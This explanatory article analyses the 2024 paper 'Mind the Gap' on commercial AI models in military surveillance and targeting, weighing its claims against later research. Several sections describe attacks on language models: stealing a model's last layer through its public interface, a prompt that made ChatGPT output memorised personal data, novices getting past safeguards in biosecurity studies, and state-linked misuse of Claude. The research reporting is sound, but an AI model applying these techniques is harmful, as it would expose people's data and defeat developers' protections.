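# "Mind the Gap": the 2024 paper on commercial AI models in military surveillance and targeting

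## The paper, its background and its reception

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, is a policy paper about what happens when armed forces use commercial AI models for surveillance and targeting. It concerns the large, general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 18 October 2024. Four days later the AI Now Institute, a US non-profit that studies the AI industry, publicised it in *New AI Now Paper Highlights Risks of Commercial AI* (2024). Khlaaf is AI Now's chief AI scientist and specialises in the safety of autonomous weapons. West is its co-executive director. Whittaker co-founded AI Now and is president of the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal.

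"Mind the Gap" makes three claims. The first is that policymakers have focused on the risk that AI will help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and have neglected surveillance and targeting, where militaries already use AI. The second is that commercial models contain personal data that nobody can reliably remove or protect, so they spread the ability to find and target people. The third is that a military that builds on a commercial model also takes on weaknesses that an enemy can exploit. Whittaker made the first claim more bluntly when she announced the paper online, writing that the focus on hypothetical AI bioweapons "is warping policy".

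"Mind the Gap" argues from 71 references, including computer-security studies, journalism, government documents and vendors' marketing, and reports no experiment. It takes what it calls a "claim-oriented" approach from safety engineering, which involves stating what a system does specifically enough that the statement could be false, then checking the evidence. It criticizes people debating military AI for rarely doing this. The paper cautiously concludes that it "may be necessary" to insulate military AI and personal data from commercial models. AI Now Institute wrote in its announcement that the separation "will be necessary".

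### From sensor to target

The paper's central term is ISTAR (intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance), the military work of finding, watching and identifying targets. For example, a drone films a road, and software flags a truck that has stopped outside the same house three nights running. An analyst links the truck to a mobile phone, and the phone to a named man. Staff put the name, the address and the likely hour into a target file. All of these steps are part of ISTAR, but the commander's decision whether to strike is not.

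Personal data, meaning information that can identify or trace a person, is used to link a phone to the man carrying it. Unlike finding a truck, which can be done with just a camera, putting a name on a list requires records about people.

The best-known American example is Project Maven, which began in 2017 with software that picked out people and objects in drone and satellite footage. According to Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, it has since added phone location, social media, radar and infrared data, and the US military has used it to identify targets in Iraq, Syria and Yemen. Militaries can use AI at several steps of a single targeting sequence. Khlaaf, interviewed for Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* (2026), described different algorithms chained together, each with its own flaws and each feeding the others.

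Those algorithms need not be foundation models, which are large AI models that developers train on broad data and that users can then adapt to many tasks, such as writing text or generating images. Maven's early software did one narrow job. The difference matters because the paper's concern about personal data is based on how developers make foundation models. They gather huge quantities of material, much of it from the open web, and some of that material is about identifiable people.

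A commercial model is a foundation model that a company builds for the general market. It remains commercial even if a contractor later fine-tunes it (trains it further) on military data, because it still builds on the original training. A military-exclusive model has no commercial model as its base. Khlaaf made this distinction in *Researchers sound alarm on dual-use AI for defense*, an article in the US defence publication Defense One. She said companies were offering models they had already trained on commercial data to the military, not models trained purely on military data.

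### Computers, encryption and chips

Proliferation is the spread of a military capability to states or groups that did not have it. Export controls are a standard tool against it. They require a seller to get the government's permission before sending certain goods, software or information abroad. The United States has two main sets of export rules. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and other defence articles, including some surveillance equipment. The Export Administration Regulations cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. They can also apply to products made abroad, such as those with 25 percent or more controlled American content.

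Khlaaf and colleagues place AI in a short history of export controls. In the 1970s the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers, with the Soviet Union in mind. In the 1990s, after a long fight, the government loosened its tight controls on strong encryption. More recently it has restricted exports of leading-edge chips, including some that companies use to train AI, while funding more chip manufacturing at home. Encryption is probably the closest parallel to AI models, since both are easy to copy.

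"Mind the Gap" infers from this history, and from the makeup of AI systems, that there is no special AI component for a new control to catch. Researchers developed the basic neural networks between the 1960s and the 1980s. Modern graphics processors made today's models feasible, but they are still processors, and existing rules already cover many of the parts. Restricting those parts would affect ordinary computing too. The paper argues that AI systems are distinctive for "what they learn (i.e., data), rather than how they learn", and concludes that export controls on AI will work only if they address training data.

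This argument holds up better as a point about law than as an account of AI. The chip rules single out hardware by its usefulness for advanced computing, so a control aimed largely at AI is possible, even if it has side effects. Models also differ in more than their data, since developers train rival models on much the same web text but produce quite different abilities by using different training methods and amounts of computing power.

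"Mind the Gap" is more convincing when it argues that the law treats data and models inconsistently. US export law already treats some information as a controlled item. In February 2024 an executive order restricted transfers of Americans' bulk sensitive personal data to "countries of concern", and its text mentioned that such data could help those countries refine AI. The order did not cover the models themselves, so a buyer barred from obtaining the records could still use a model trained on them. How much of the records the buyer could recover from the model is a disputed technical question.

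### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

The paper's evidence that AI-assisted targeting kills civilians comes from Gaza, mostly from reporting by +972 Magazine, an Israel-based publication. In 2023 and 2024, the magazine described three systems the Israeli military was using. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, producing a list of names. Where's Daddy tracks people on such a list and sends an alert when one enters the family home. Defense One cites +972's finding that Lavender's error rate was near 10 percent. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants and has called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

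Khlaaf told Defense One that the data used in Israeli targeting included WhatsApp metadata and material from Google Photos. She objected that being in a WhatsApp group with a Hamas member should not qualify anyone for a death sentence.

Specialists usually class tools like these as decision-support systems, the subject of a review by Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*. The European Institute of the Mediterranean (IEMed, 2025) puts Israel's targeting software in this class and says it may clean raw sensor data, search it for usable intelligence, generate details of a target and help plan the strike. The label suggests that a person still makes the decision, but *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, a legal study of the reported Israeli practice, argues that such systems now play a part in identifying, selecting and nominating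 targets, and that this can displace meaningful human involvement.

None of the three systems is a foundation model, as Khlaaf and colleagues state twice. They cite the systems as a precedent because a military has already acted on error-prone predictions drawn from personal data, with many civilian deaths, and commercial foundation models are now offered for similar work. Defense One wrongly reported that Israel was "already employing pattern-extrapolating foundation models" through Where's Daddy and Lavender. Readers who believed this would count the deaths in Gaza as direct evidence about commercial foundation models, but Khlaaf and colleagues use them only as an analogy.

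The analogy with Lavender shows that a military may act on predictions of this quality, but it is much weaker evidence of what a commercial model would add. Whittaker told Defense One that Ukraine cannot build anything like Lavender partly because it lacks fine-grained surveillance data on the whole Russian population. So Lavender depended on scarce data from a state's close surveillance of a particular population. Scraped web text contains plenty of personal information, but it is not obviously a substitute for that data.

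In October 2024, the paper's examples of foundation models in targeting were largely sales pitches. Microsoft had proposed that images from OpenAI's generator DALL-E could help Pentagon computers interpret the battlefield. Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, had presented an "AI ammo-factory" to US Special Operations Command. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, was advertising a platform that would write targeting reports from open sources. A few paragraphs later, the paper refers back to the Primer example and says that models "are being used" for such reports, but an advertisement can't establish that. AI Now's announcement named the three Israeli systems and said that plans were under way to integrate foundation models "into these systems", but the paper describes no such plan. Adoption did follow in the United States. Toh and Ayoub record that in July 2025 the Pentagon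 engaged OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google to prototype AI agents for a range of missions.

### The word "covert"

The paper's subtitle is *Foundation Models and the Covert Proliferation of Military Intelligence, Surveillance, and Targeting*. The word "covert" appears only there, so readers have to infer its meaning from the argument. It most likely means that the capability spreads unnoticed inside civilian products, since "Mind the Gap" describes no smuggling or secret programme. When a company sells access to a chatbot or gives a model away, the user receives whatever the model has absorbed about people, and export officials see nothing resembling a weapon cross a border.

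A narrower sense would also fit. An adversary might recover pieces of the training data by querying a model through its public interface, and then there would be no shipment to license. Neither sense requires the company to be hiding anything, so "unnoticed" would have been a plainer word.

### Reception

Defense One gave the paper its fullest press coverage, in an article published on the day of the release and based on interviews with all three authors. In the interviews, they extended the paper's argument to current policy. West criticised the Pentagon's reliance on voluntary AI principles while the government was speeding generative AI through FedRAMP, its security approval process for cloud services. Whittaker argued that broader US privacy law could serve national security by leaving adversaries less personal data to exploit. The article quoted no critics of the paper.

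The paper received a second round of attention in November 2024, when Meta opened its Llama models to US agencies and contractors working on national security. Clegg (2024), Meta's president of global affairs, announced the decision in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. The technology news site TechCrunch cited the paper as a caution, in a passage that AI Now later excerpted under the headline *Meta says it’s making its Llama models available for US national security* (2024). The passage warned of personal data that adversaries could exfiltrate and weaponise, and of weaknesses that cannot currently be fixed. The wording of both warnings is closer to AI Now's announcement than to the paper. Digital Watch's *Meta supports national security with Llama AI for US agencies* gave a shorter version, saying only that adversaries might misuse AI tools because of data vulnerabilities. It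 omitted the argument about CBRN weapons that opens the paper.

The most substantial scholarly use of *Mind the Gap* is in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), which is not independent of it because Khlaaf co-wrote both. The 2025 paper contains the proceedings of a meeting on open AI and safety that Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics held in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, with more than 45 participants. It cites *Mind the Gap* in five footnotes, all in a section on what existing lists of AI harms leave out. It adopts the earlier paper's concern about personal data in ISTAR, its demand for traceability (a documented record of every component, data source and contributor behind a system) and its account of the Gaza systems, including the statement that these are not foundation models.

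The co-authors give the passage some weight, since they include people from Google DeepMind, Hugging Face, Mistral and Meta, and the text lists Meta among the companies willing to supply models for national security work. But the practical part of the proceedings, a survey of safety tools and the gaps between them, covers matters such as child safety, harmful content and bias, and military use comes up only in the discussion of omissions.

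Other independent academic citations are hard to find. Toh and Ayoub, writing for the Brennan Center for Justice, a US law and policy institute, share many of the paper's concerns, but the traceable influence is theirs on *Mind the Gap*, which cites earlier work by each of them. Journalists have kept the argument in circulation mainly by returning to its authors for comment. In a story about xAI's Pentagon contract, which AI Now Institute excerpted as *Musk’s xAI was a late addition to the Pentagon’s set*, West said it was too risky to mix personal information from the web with military applications. Khlaaf repeated the warning about commercial models in *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, which AI Now also excerpted.

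Nobody appears to have published a direct rebuttal of the paper, but few independent writers have engaged with it at all, so the lack of one is little evidence in its favour. Supporters of commercial AI in defence have mostly made their own case without responding to the paper, as Clegg did when he wrote that responsible uses of open models "promote global security".

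## Whether policy has watched the wrong risks

Khlaaf and colleagues argue that fear of CBRN weapons shaped the rules on AI, and that the resulting rules miss military targeting. They start with the hypothesis, which they consider unproven, that models gain unforeseen abilities as developers use more computing power to train them, perhaps including the ability to help someone build a CBRN weapon. Policymakers who accepted this hypothesis turned to compute thresholds, which are rules that apply to a model once its training has used more than a set number of calculations. They also turned to restrictions on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who holds the weights can run and alter the model.

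President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the data was mainly biological sequences. It also called for oversight of who held the weights of powerful models and how they protected them.

Khlaaf and colleagues object to the 10²⁶ threshold for training compute. They argue that almost no existing model reached it, that developers can match a large model's abilities with much less computing, and that militaries often want a model tuned for one job, and such a model can be small. They also argue that debating whether to publish model weights is "futile" because outsiders can extract training data and parameters through a model's public interface.

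### How many models cross the threshold

"Almost no existing models" was accurate in October 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, lists no model above 10²⁶ in the records behind *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) until xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It projected about 10 such models by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, with plausible extremes of 10 and 80. A separate Epoch AI list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10²⁵, but only two with estimates above 10²⁶: Grok-3 and, speculatively, Claude Opus 4. Developers often withhold the figures, and no public count seems to cover all of 2026, so the best available number for December 2026 is the projection of roughly 30.

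So the statement is out of date, but the low count was always a weak objection to a rule aimed at the next generation of models. The paper's better point is that the order overlooked military uses already under way. More models crossing the threshold wouldn't fix that, because a company can report how it trained and secured a model without revealing who is using it to pick targets.

Khlaaf and colleagues also write that thresholds "falsely correlate" compute with capability. This goes too far, because the two are related, though loosely. Epoch AI calls training compute a useful proxy, and its estimates of compute from benchmark scores alone were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Some models don't fit the pattern well, such as Grok 4, which had more pretraining than any earlier model but, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, did not seem markedly better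 than smaller rivals. Developers can also stay under a threshold on purpose. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists four ways that Pistillo and Villalobos identified: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more computing power when the model runs instead of when it trains.

### What the model-stealing study recovered

Part of the support for "futile" comes from Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), who in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* attacked commercial models using only ordinary customer access. To pick its next word, a language model uses its last layer to turn an internal state of a few thousand numbers into a score for every entry in a much larger vocabulary. However many prompts an attacker sends, the lists of scores vary in only as many independent ways as the internal state has numbers. With slightly more lists than that,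 the attacker can use standard linear algebra to find the size of the internal state, and then the last layer itself, up to an unknown linear transformation.

For under $20, the team recovered the whole last layer of ada and babbage, two small OpenAI models. For gpt-3.5-turbo they recovered only the size of the internal state, and estimated that recovering the full layer would cost under $2,000. They described what they recovered as a "relatively small" part of the model. In LLaMA 65B, an open model they also tested, the last layer has 32,000 by 8,192 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the model's parameters. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. Nobody has extended it past one layer, and *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) attributes this to limits on what can be learned from the outputs, not to an undiscovered method.

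This is poor evidence that withholding weights is futile. A better argument starts from the paper's definition of model extraction as training a new model on another model's outputs. Engineers usually call this distillation, and Anthropic (2026) lists it among the misuse of Claude that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Still, distillation produces an imitation, and a company that keeps its weights can detect the copying and ban the account. It can't do this to someone who has downloaded the weights. It is fairer to call withholding weights futile against training-data extraction, since an attacker who recovers personal records by querying a model doesn't need its weights.

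### The case for putting CBRN first

People who defend the focus on CBRN weapons usually start with who could do the harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that advanced models could lower the barriers for a terrorist or a state-affiliated group planning a high-impact attack. On this view, a group without an army could kill on a vast scale with a biological weapon, whereas targeting software is most useful to someone who already has an army. Anthropic has defended as a precaution the protections "narrowly focused" on CBRN weapons that it added when it released Claude Opus 4. It cited the model's improving test results and did not claim that the model had proved dangerous.

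Compute thresholds also have a modest defence. Raman and colleagues call compute the "common initial metric" for finding models that need further scrutiny. Regulators can use it as a first filter before anyone has tested a model, and it isn't meant to measure danger. This answers much of the complaint about capability in "Mind the Gap", but a first filter for CBRN risk still doesn't screen models for use in targeting.

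Raman and colleagues cite "Mind the Gap" and agree that a narrow focus on advanced misuse could lead to "over-indexing on specialized thresholds". They widened their own list to include discrimination and economic disruption, but military targeting isn't among its eight categories.

One could reply that other law governs militaries. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, cites the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons. In the same month as "Mind the Gap", the Biden administration issued a national security memorandum telling agencies to identify and prohibit unacceptable AI risks. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, described in *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026), also requires states to assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. The United States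 has not ratified that protocol, but it reviews new weapons under its own policy.

These rules weaken the suggestion that nobody was watching military AI, but they govern only what a military does with its own tools. They don't address proliferation, the main risk described in the paper, because a U.S. weapons review doesn't affect what a foreign force does with a commercial model.

### Can models help people make biological weapons?

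In 2024 Khlaaf and colleagues called the CBRN danger "hypothetical". There is now much more evidence, nearly all of it about biology. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity, some taking up to 13 hours. Novices with access to several leading models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts working without models on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Almost 90 percent reported little difficulty getting sensitive information past the models' safeguards. The participants knew whether they had a model, which may have affected their effort, and the study did not test laboratory work.

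*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. In summer 2025 the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little lab experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. Participants had eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence, with no instruction beyond training in safety and in using the models. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 without (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence of tasks. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

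The models may have helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five individual tasks, and pooling the results gave an estimated 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made no difference or slightly worsened performance.

Many readers took this to mean that practical skill was the barrier. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that some people had instead failed because they used the wrong DNA fragments or the wrong method. With colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, they checked chat transcripts and lab notebooks from one task, which began with choosing the fragments at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with models who chose correctly, of whom only 12, or 21 percent, then succeeded at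 the bench. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right fragments and the right method, so the success rate at the bench could have been as high as 41 percent. The models had often given bad advice, and the reanalysis reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 2025 result therefore probably understates what current models can do for a novice, although the reanalysis is no substitute for a new trial and the people who chose correctly may just have been more able.

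Other recent evidence is mixed. The UK AI Security Institute found that models had improved at biology questions but still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA) from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses* (2026). In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for biological research potentially relevant to weapons, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The users were scientists, not novices, and had got around Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work. However, the company was uncertain about their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

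An AI-assisted biological attack is still hypothetical, since none of this evidence includes one, but there is now evidence that models give meaningful help with the knowledge involved. "Mind the Gap" contrasted an imagined CBRN danger with a real targeting danger. That contrast was also weaker than it seemed, because the paper's own examples of foundation models in targeting were mostly sales pitches in 2024.

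### Small models and military targets

Gupta and Reddie, both at the University of California, Berkeley, reject compute thresholds as firmly as Khlaaf and colleagues do. They use "LLM mirage" to mean the mistaken belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it. Unlike Khlaaf and colleagues, they think the most consequential military AI systems are small and built for one task.

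"Mind the Gap" gives two examples that no plausible compute threshold would catch. The better one is from Ukraine, whose military uses models with millions of parameters, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. These run on Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which have roughly a fourteenth of the computing power of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chip. The other is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to pick out radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers.

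Khlaaf and colleagues say that narrow military models can be more effective at a given task. This supports the paper's criticism of thresholds but undercuts its recommendations, which are mostly about commercial foundation models and the personal data inside them. Lavender, the paper's main precedent, was not a foundation model, and removing every name from ChatGPT's training data would not make it harder to build a detector for destroyer radars.

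The emphasis in "Mind the Gap" can reasonably be defended. Hickey argues that foundation models make it much cheaper to turn a civilian capability into a military one, because a model that handles customer queries can be adapted to intelligence analysis. This fits with the Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, which expects current use to be mostly text, code, analysis and simulation. Small detectors find ships and vehicles, while general models are better suited to reading records and connecting them to a person. The concern in "Mind the Gap" is more plausible for this work with records, which is only part of targeting.

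Gupta and Reddie would replace thresholds with a definition of weaponization based on intent and demonstrated capability, plus continually updated tests of tasks such as recognising targets. A crop-monitoring model that needed substantial retraining to find military targets would not count as weaponized. But their definition covers anything that creates an "asymmetric advantage in conflict", including logistics software, so it may be too broad to help an export official. Testing would also miss detectors that foreign militaries build for themselves, since they have no reason to submit them.

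### What the rules cover now

No known model reached the 2023 order's main threshold while the order was in force. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, a month before Grok-3 came out.

Five days before the revocation, the Commerce Department had issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended export controls from chips to trained model weights. Trusted allies got easier access, countries of concern faced denials, and the rest got quotas. GovAI's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* notes that the framework used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to identify "controlled models". Khlaaf and colleagues had asked for something similar, a restriction on models as well as data, but the framework selected models by compute and ignored the personal data in them. Within four months the department announced it would rescind the framework, citing burdens on industry and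 harm to diplomacy. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame these reversals on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm, which left the thresholds open to bargaining.

As of December 2026, no US federal rule appears to require a licence for exporting model weights as such. Other laws still use training-compute thresholds. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026). The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). GovAI expects between 103 and 306 models to exceed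 the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and some researchers want to raise it to 10²⁶.

Article 2 of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company selling a general-purpose model in Europe still has duties for the model, but a targeting system that an army builds on it falls outside the Act. Fear of CBRN weapons can't explain the exclusion, because it was already in the European Commission's first draft in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Governments often exempt their own armed forces from civilian rules, and "Mind the Gap" gives little evidence that they would have covered military AI if they had worried less about bioweapons.

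The AI companies' safety frameworks have the same gap. Raman and colleagues found that those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities, and that some also considered persuasion and deception. Targeting was not among the shared categories, and there is no sign that later versions have added it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) identifies a broader omission in the frameworks, which set out what developers must do as models become more capable but contain little about who may obtain those capabilities. Anthropic does act against surveillance and conventional weapons development, both of which appear in its September 2026 misuse report, but it does so by policing its users. A military customer with a contract is in a very different position from a user the company can simply ban.

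## Whether personal data in commercial models spreads military capability

The central argument of Khlaaf and colleagues is that developers train commercial models on material that includes personal data, the models retain some of it, and outsiders can extract it through ordinary access. They add that the data is useful to intelligence services, that adversaries can use the same models as everyone else, and that nobody can reliably remove the data from the models. If all of this is right, a company that sells access to a chatbot is also exporting some ability to find and target people.

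Few people dispute that the training data contains personal information. Stanford HAI's *Data Privacy and Foundation Models* (2026) treats mass scraping of this information as a normal part of building a model, and Khlaaf and colleagues write that some of the data comes from brokers. The later steps in the argument are less certain, especially the claim about usefulness.

### What extraction has recovered

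Training-data extraction means recovering pieces of a model's training data from its outputs. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) provides much of the evidence that it works on a large scale. The researchers had nine open models each generate a billion tokens (words or parts of words) and searched the output for 50-token runs that also appeared word for word in the training data. These copies made up about 0.2 to 1.4 percent of the output, depending on the model. Larger models tended to reproduce more.

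ChatGPT looked much safer at first, with copied training data making up only 0.02 percent of its output. The team then found a kind of prompt that stopped it responding like a chatbot and made it produce raw web text. For $200 in fees, they collected more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data, and they estimated that the model had memorised about a gigabyte in all. Of 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9 percent contained memorised personal data. One reproduced a person's email signature, including contact details.

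A leading commercial model did retain personal data, and a paying customer could extract it. It is less clear that the customer would learn much about any particular person, since the attack didn't control which data came out and the team recovered details of only dozens of people. Nasr and colleagues mention recovering chosen passages only as a possibility for future attacks. When they gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages they knew it had memorised, it completed 3.5 percent of them exactly. Their method worked on no other production model they tried, and they gave OpenAI 90 days to address the problem before publishing.

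The team confirmed personal data as memorised only if they could find it in nine terabytes of public web text, so it had already been on the open web. An intelligence service that wanted one person's address would probably do better with a search engine. Extraction would be a much bigger problem if a developer had trained on private data, such as hospital files or a broker's location records, because an outsider might have no other way to get it. The paper doesn't say how much of any model's training data comes from brokers.

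### Deleting data from a trained model

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Khlaaf and colleagues write that it can expose the records it is supposed to remove. They conclude that "no effective approaches exist" that reliably prevent current foundation models from exposing personal data.

"Mind the Gap" cites *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, by Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), for its claim that unlearning can backfire. They compared models trained with one person's record to the same models retrained without it. Using the difference between the two versions, they could rebuild the deleted record almost perfectly for linear regression, and they recovered recognisable copies of deleted images from slightly more complex models. But all the models were simple, one with about 40,000 parameters, and the attacker needed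 the parameters of both versions. In 2024, this was weak evidence for a claim about foundation models.

Later work has strengthened it. In *Breaking the Gold Standard*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) tried a similar idea on two small language models, Phi-1.5 and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned each model on a dataset, then fine-tuned the original model again without a tenth of the data. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to recover the rest. On one benchmark, an attacker with only the Phi-1.5 version trained on all the data recovered 10.1 percent of the passages exactly, while an attacker with both versions recovered 22.4 percent. For Llama 2 the gain was smaller, from 38.4 to 43.8 percent.

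More encouragingly, an attacker with only the cleaned model recovered between 0.4 and 1.3 percent in the same experiments. Leaving data out therefore works if nobody has kept a version of the model that contains it. But once a developer has let people download a model's weights, somebody has almost certainly kept such a version.

Adjusting a finished model takes less computation than retraining it but works less well. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, reports that supposedly deleted information can return when someone trains the model further, even on harmless or unrelated text. Khlaaf and colleagues are therefore largely right about data in models already in circulation, but they go too far if they mean that a developer can do nothing beforehand. Bertran and colleagues themselves point to differential privacy, a way of training that puts a mathematical limit on what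 anyone can infer about a single record. It can be effective, but it usually makes a model less accurate, which gives companies a reason to avoid it.

### A recalled name and a purchased dataset

Even if a developer removed every personal detail from its training data, an operator could still give the finished model a file of personal data and ask who in it is worth watching. This is the most serious difficulty for the paper's argument. No critic appears to have published this objection in reply to Khlaaf and colleagues, so it is better read as a test of their reasoning than as one side of an existing dispute.

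Suppose an officer asks a chatbot about an engineer at a missile plant, and it gives his name and home town from a conference page in its training data. The answer may be years old or made up. Removing the page from the training data would remove the answer, although the page would still be online. Now suppose the officer instead buys a file of phone locations and has a model pick out every phone that is at the plant during the day and list where each one is at night. Cleaning the model's training data would not prevent this, because the model needs no prior knowledge of anyone in the file. The list of addresses is also far more useful to a targeting team than the chatbot's answer.

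Files like this are for sale. According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, US Special Operations Command bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the US military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. Older software mostly linked such records through a shared identifier such as a phone number. Language models can also identify people from the content and style of their writing.

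The paper's own example of a model used against individuals resembles the purchased file. In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, connected Meta's camera glasses to a commercial face-search service, PimEyes, and to a language model. 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses* reported that the wearer could use a stranger's face to find their name, phone number and home address. Khlaaf and colleagues present this as evidence that such uses are "no longer hypothetical". But according to Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams*, PimEyes found the face, the model worked from the pages the search returned, and the addresses came from sources on the web. A model trained without personal data would probably have done just as well. The students seem to have seen the databases as the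 problem, since they published advice on how people can remove themselves from them, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab notes.

Some recent tests come close to separating what a model has memorised from what it can infer. For Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), researchers gave several models a search tool and a week of tweets from each of 1,697 anonymised users, and asked where each user lived. The models' median errors ranged from 20 to 31 km. To check whether the models had memorised this old, public dataset, the researchers also gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users. The models did no better than if they had guessed New York every time, so their success came from the posts and the searches. However, the pseudonyms were arbitrary codes, and real names might have prompted more recall.

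In another test, the models had to work out where 6,000 photographs were taken without a search tool. The best model's median error was 37 km. Top players of GeoGuessr, a similar game played with street images, miss by about 151 km. The models do gain this skill from training, but it relies on knowledge of places, so a rule about personal data would not affect most of it.

Anthropic argues that the cost of analysis has protected people from this kind of targeting more than secrecy has. Data about them was often online or for sale, but few organisations could pay enough analysts to go through it. In a test on simulated social media posts, one Claude model took about 11 minutes to assess a file that a person would need two and a half hours just to read.

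A defender of the paper could answer that models read people's posts well partly because they trained on so many of them. Personal data would then contribute to the skill even if the model retained no individual's details. This is plausible, but it would make the problem harder to fix, because a developer could delete every name and address and still have a model that reads posts well.

Khlaaf has since put her argument more broadly. Kugler, in *Could AI Supercharge the Government Surveillance Stack?*, quotes her as saying that "disparate datasets can be consolidated into a centralized model" that can draw inferences about whole populations. The objection doesn't apply to this version, because it doesn't depend on what data the original developer included. Under this version, the agencies and brokers who hold the datasets also matter at least as much as the companies that train the models.

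### Who has used the models, and with whose data

The paper warned that adversaries could use commercial models for surveillance and targeting, and some now do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes users linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali, among others:

- An Iranian unit had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets and ended up with a list of 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.
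- A Chinese operator gave Claude messages taken in bulk from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, in order to find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur armed units. The operator spoke no Arabic, so Claude drafted the approaches in Syrian dialect.
- In Mali, a lone consultant used Claude to write software for a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards and can produce a dossier on any phone number.
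- An Iranian-linked user compiled targeting handbooks on US naval forces, including a roster of personnel taken from the captions of public military photographs.

The naval case is the closest to military targeting. In all four cases, the operators already held the personal data or gathered it themselves, sometimes with tools that Claude had helped to build. Anthropic describes no case in which the useful information was personal data from Claude's training. This is only moderate evidence, because the company selected its most notable cases, and someone asking Claude about a named person would look much like any other user. Still, a government with access to a whole country's call records has little need for the personal data a chatbot retains from training.

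Not all of this is proliferation in the strict sense, since China and Iran were watching the same groups long before they had Claude. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*. The Mali case looks more like a new capability, because one person did work that would normally take a team of engineers. Banning him achieved little, because the finished platform runs on local models that Anthropic can't switch off.

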